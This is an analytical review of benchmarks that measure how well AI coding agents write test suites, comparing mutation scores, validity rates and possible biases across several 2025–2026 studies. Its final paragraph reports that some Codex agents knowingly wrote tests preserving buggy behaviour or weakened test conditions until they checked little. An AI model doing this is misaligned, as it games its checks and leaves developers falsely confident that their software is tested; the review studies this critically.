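Most mutants would look nearly perfect if they were scored by pass rate, as programs are. A mutant that fails one test out of 679 has a pass rate of 99.85%. A program with a pass rate of 91.8% fails about 56 tests, so it should be much easier to catch. If the program had five unrelated faults and a suite had a 55% chance of detecting each, the suite would miss all five less than 2% of the time. It would probably show that the program needs more work but leave some faults undetected.

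This calculation is too generous if an agent overlooks the same requirement in its program and its tests. Running each agent's suite on its own program could show whether this happens, but Egashira and colleagues don't report doing so. *Built on Broken Assumptions* reports this experiment for a small number of projects, with very different results for different models.

The choice of mutants also lowers the scores. The researchers selected faults that few tests detect, whereas many real faults affect several features at once. A fault can be so narrow that only one particular input reveals it. For hostctl, a tool that manages domain names on a computer, an agent produced a mutant that failed only on the three exact names in the reference test. When told to change the program's logic instead, it produced one that dropped every domain after the first, whatever their names. The benchmark uses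 the second kind, and the researchers checked for mutants with hard-coded inputs and removed any they found.

The reference suites kill every mutant because the researchers discarded any that survived. A score of 100% is therefore possible, but it doesn't show what a skilled human tester would achieve, and TestSuiteBench has no human scores. The reference suites also have gaps. *SpecFirst* (2026), which uses the original ProgramBench suites, reports that they run an average of 79.7% of a program's lines. The specifications and mutants come from these tests, so both probably leave out behaviour that the tests miss.

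Another possible source of bias is that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the specifications and mutants and was also one of the models tested. Its middling score doesn't suggest a large advantage, but its tendencies could still have affected which faults entered the benchmark. The validity and pass rates are also high partly because the researchers revised each specification until agents could work from it. They made similar revisions when an unclear passage let a mutant survive, yet mutation scores stayed low.

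The results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. Leading agents write test suites that miss many faults in individual requirements, even when given an unusually detailed specification and warned about mutation testing. This matters for software that an agent builds without human review, because a suite of mostly valid tests can easily make the software seem well tested.

### Smaller tasks and easier mutants

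The difference between testing a problem in general and finding one particular fault also appears in much smaller programs. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) presents TestCase-Eval, which contains 500 Codeforces problems and 200 wrong human submissions to each. In one task, a model reads the problem and writes up to 20 inputs, and its score is the share of wrong programs that fail on at least one of them. In the other, the model reads one wrong program and writes a single input to make that program fail.

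| | One input, program hidden | Twenty inputs, program hidden | One input, program visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 80.0% | 36.5% |

Qwen3-32B was almost as good as the experts at writing a varied set of inputs. But the experts did far better when they could read the faulty program, while the two models did slightly worse. This suggests that the models were poor at working out which input would trigger a fault in a program they could read. It doesn't prove that seeing the code harmed them, because the tasks use different selections of wrong programs.

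These models date from 2025, and the human scores come from only two experts working on 20 problems. The models wrote only inputs, so wrong expected outputs could not have lowered their scores. Their weakness in the second task must therefore have come from their choice of inputs, as Sol's apparently did in TestSuiteBench.

*SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on reported bugs in real projects. The benchmark has 800 tasks, 500 of them from SWE-bench Verified, and 2,636 mutants. A suite reproduces a bug if it fails on the original code and passes on the corrected code. Using a simple agent program, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced the bug in 29.8% of the Python tasks and killed 63.7% of the mutants. DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced 10.2% of the bugs and killed 36.2% of the mutants. The published definition of the kill rate doesn't exclude tests that fail on correct code, so false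 alarms may account for some of the kills.

Switching to Claude Code, an agent program with better tools for editing files, raised the share of bugs DeepSeek reproduced to 20.4%, but the share of mutants it killed rose only to 39.1%. The better tools prevented many formatting and editing errors but helped the model much less with finding subtle faults.

Sun and colleagues also show how strongly the mutation score depends on the mutants. They compared three ways of making them:

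| Model | Simple rules | Model with a few examples | Agent, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 69.5% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.9% | 52.9% | 36.2% |
| Average of seven models | 71.0% | 55.0% | 39.8% |

The simple mutants come from rules such as replacing a plus with a minus. For the last column, an agent wrote subtler faults based on mistakes that models commonly make. The researchers ran ten generated test suites on each of these mutants and favoured the ones that the most suites missed. Scores on these mutants are lower because the researchers selected them for being hard to detect. But they also reveal differences between models such as Claude and DeepSeek, which score almost equally well on the simple mutants.

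An earlier Claude model wrote the mutants, which might have favoured Claude's tests. When the researchers had DeepSeek or Qwen write the mutants instead, the scores changed by at most 1.5 points and the ranking of models stayed nearly the same. A similar check would help show whether Sol's role affected the results of TestSuiteBench.

Validity can also change sharply while fault detection changes much less. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, tested 12 models on 3,909 complex Python functions. On average, 41.3% of the tests were valid and the mutation score, a measure of fault detection, was 40.2%. On an older set of simpler programs, the figures were 91.8% and 49.7%.

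### Agents that can read the code

TestSuiteBench hides the program from the test writer, but in everyday work, agents more often write tests for code that already exists. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* has 90 tasks of this kind, in which an agent adds missing tests to a large project. The agent's tests must all pass on the existing code and fail after the relevant code is removed. A model also judges the tests, which must include every required check on a list that experts wrote.

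Claude Fable 5.1 completed 67.0% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% for Claude Opus 5, 53.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 50.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 45.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each figure has a margin of error of five or six points. In an analysis of earlier models, the most common failure was again a missing test for some expected behaviour. Models that wrote more tests did not score higher, but this benchmark, unlike TestSuiteBench, penalises irrelevant tests.

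A study from November 2026 provides the human comparison that TestSuiteBench lacks. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had three agents write new ones. The agents could read and run the code:

| Author of the tests | Mutants killed | Lines of code run | Tests that still pass on empty functions |
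|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 81.8% | 92.6% | 13.5% |
| Cursor with Grok 4.6 | 77.6% | 91.3% | 12.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.4% | 87.3% | 8.1% |
| The projects' programmers | 62.5% | 76.2% | 10.7% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced each function with one that does nothing useful. A test that still passes is valid but checks almost nothing about the function. Such tests were about as common in the agents' suites as in the human-written ones.

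All three agents beat the programmers on average, although Codex only matched them on the largest projects. Opus and Sol scored higher than in TestSuiteBench, but this doesn't show that they had improved, because these mutants came from simple rules, the projects were different, and the agents could see the code. The comparison with programmers also favours the agents in one respect, since their only task was to write a full test suite, while the programmers had to fit testing around other work. Pasternak and colleagues work for Code Metal, which translates code between programming languages. They note that business software often has more mature tests than the projects they studied.

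Agents that can read a program may also write its faults into their tests, as in the leap-year example. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 Codex runs and found that 11.1% had bad conditions in their final tests. In some cases the agent recognised that the program's behaviour was wrong but wrote a test to preserve it anyway. In others, it weakened a condition until the test no longer checked what it was meant to.
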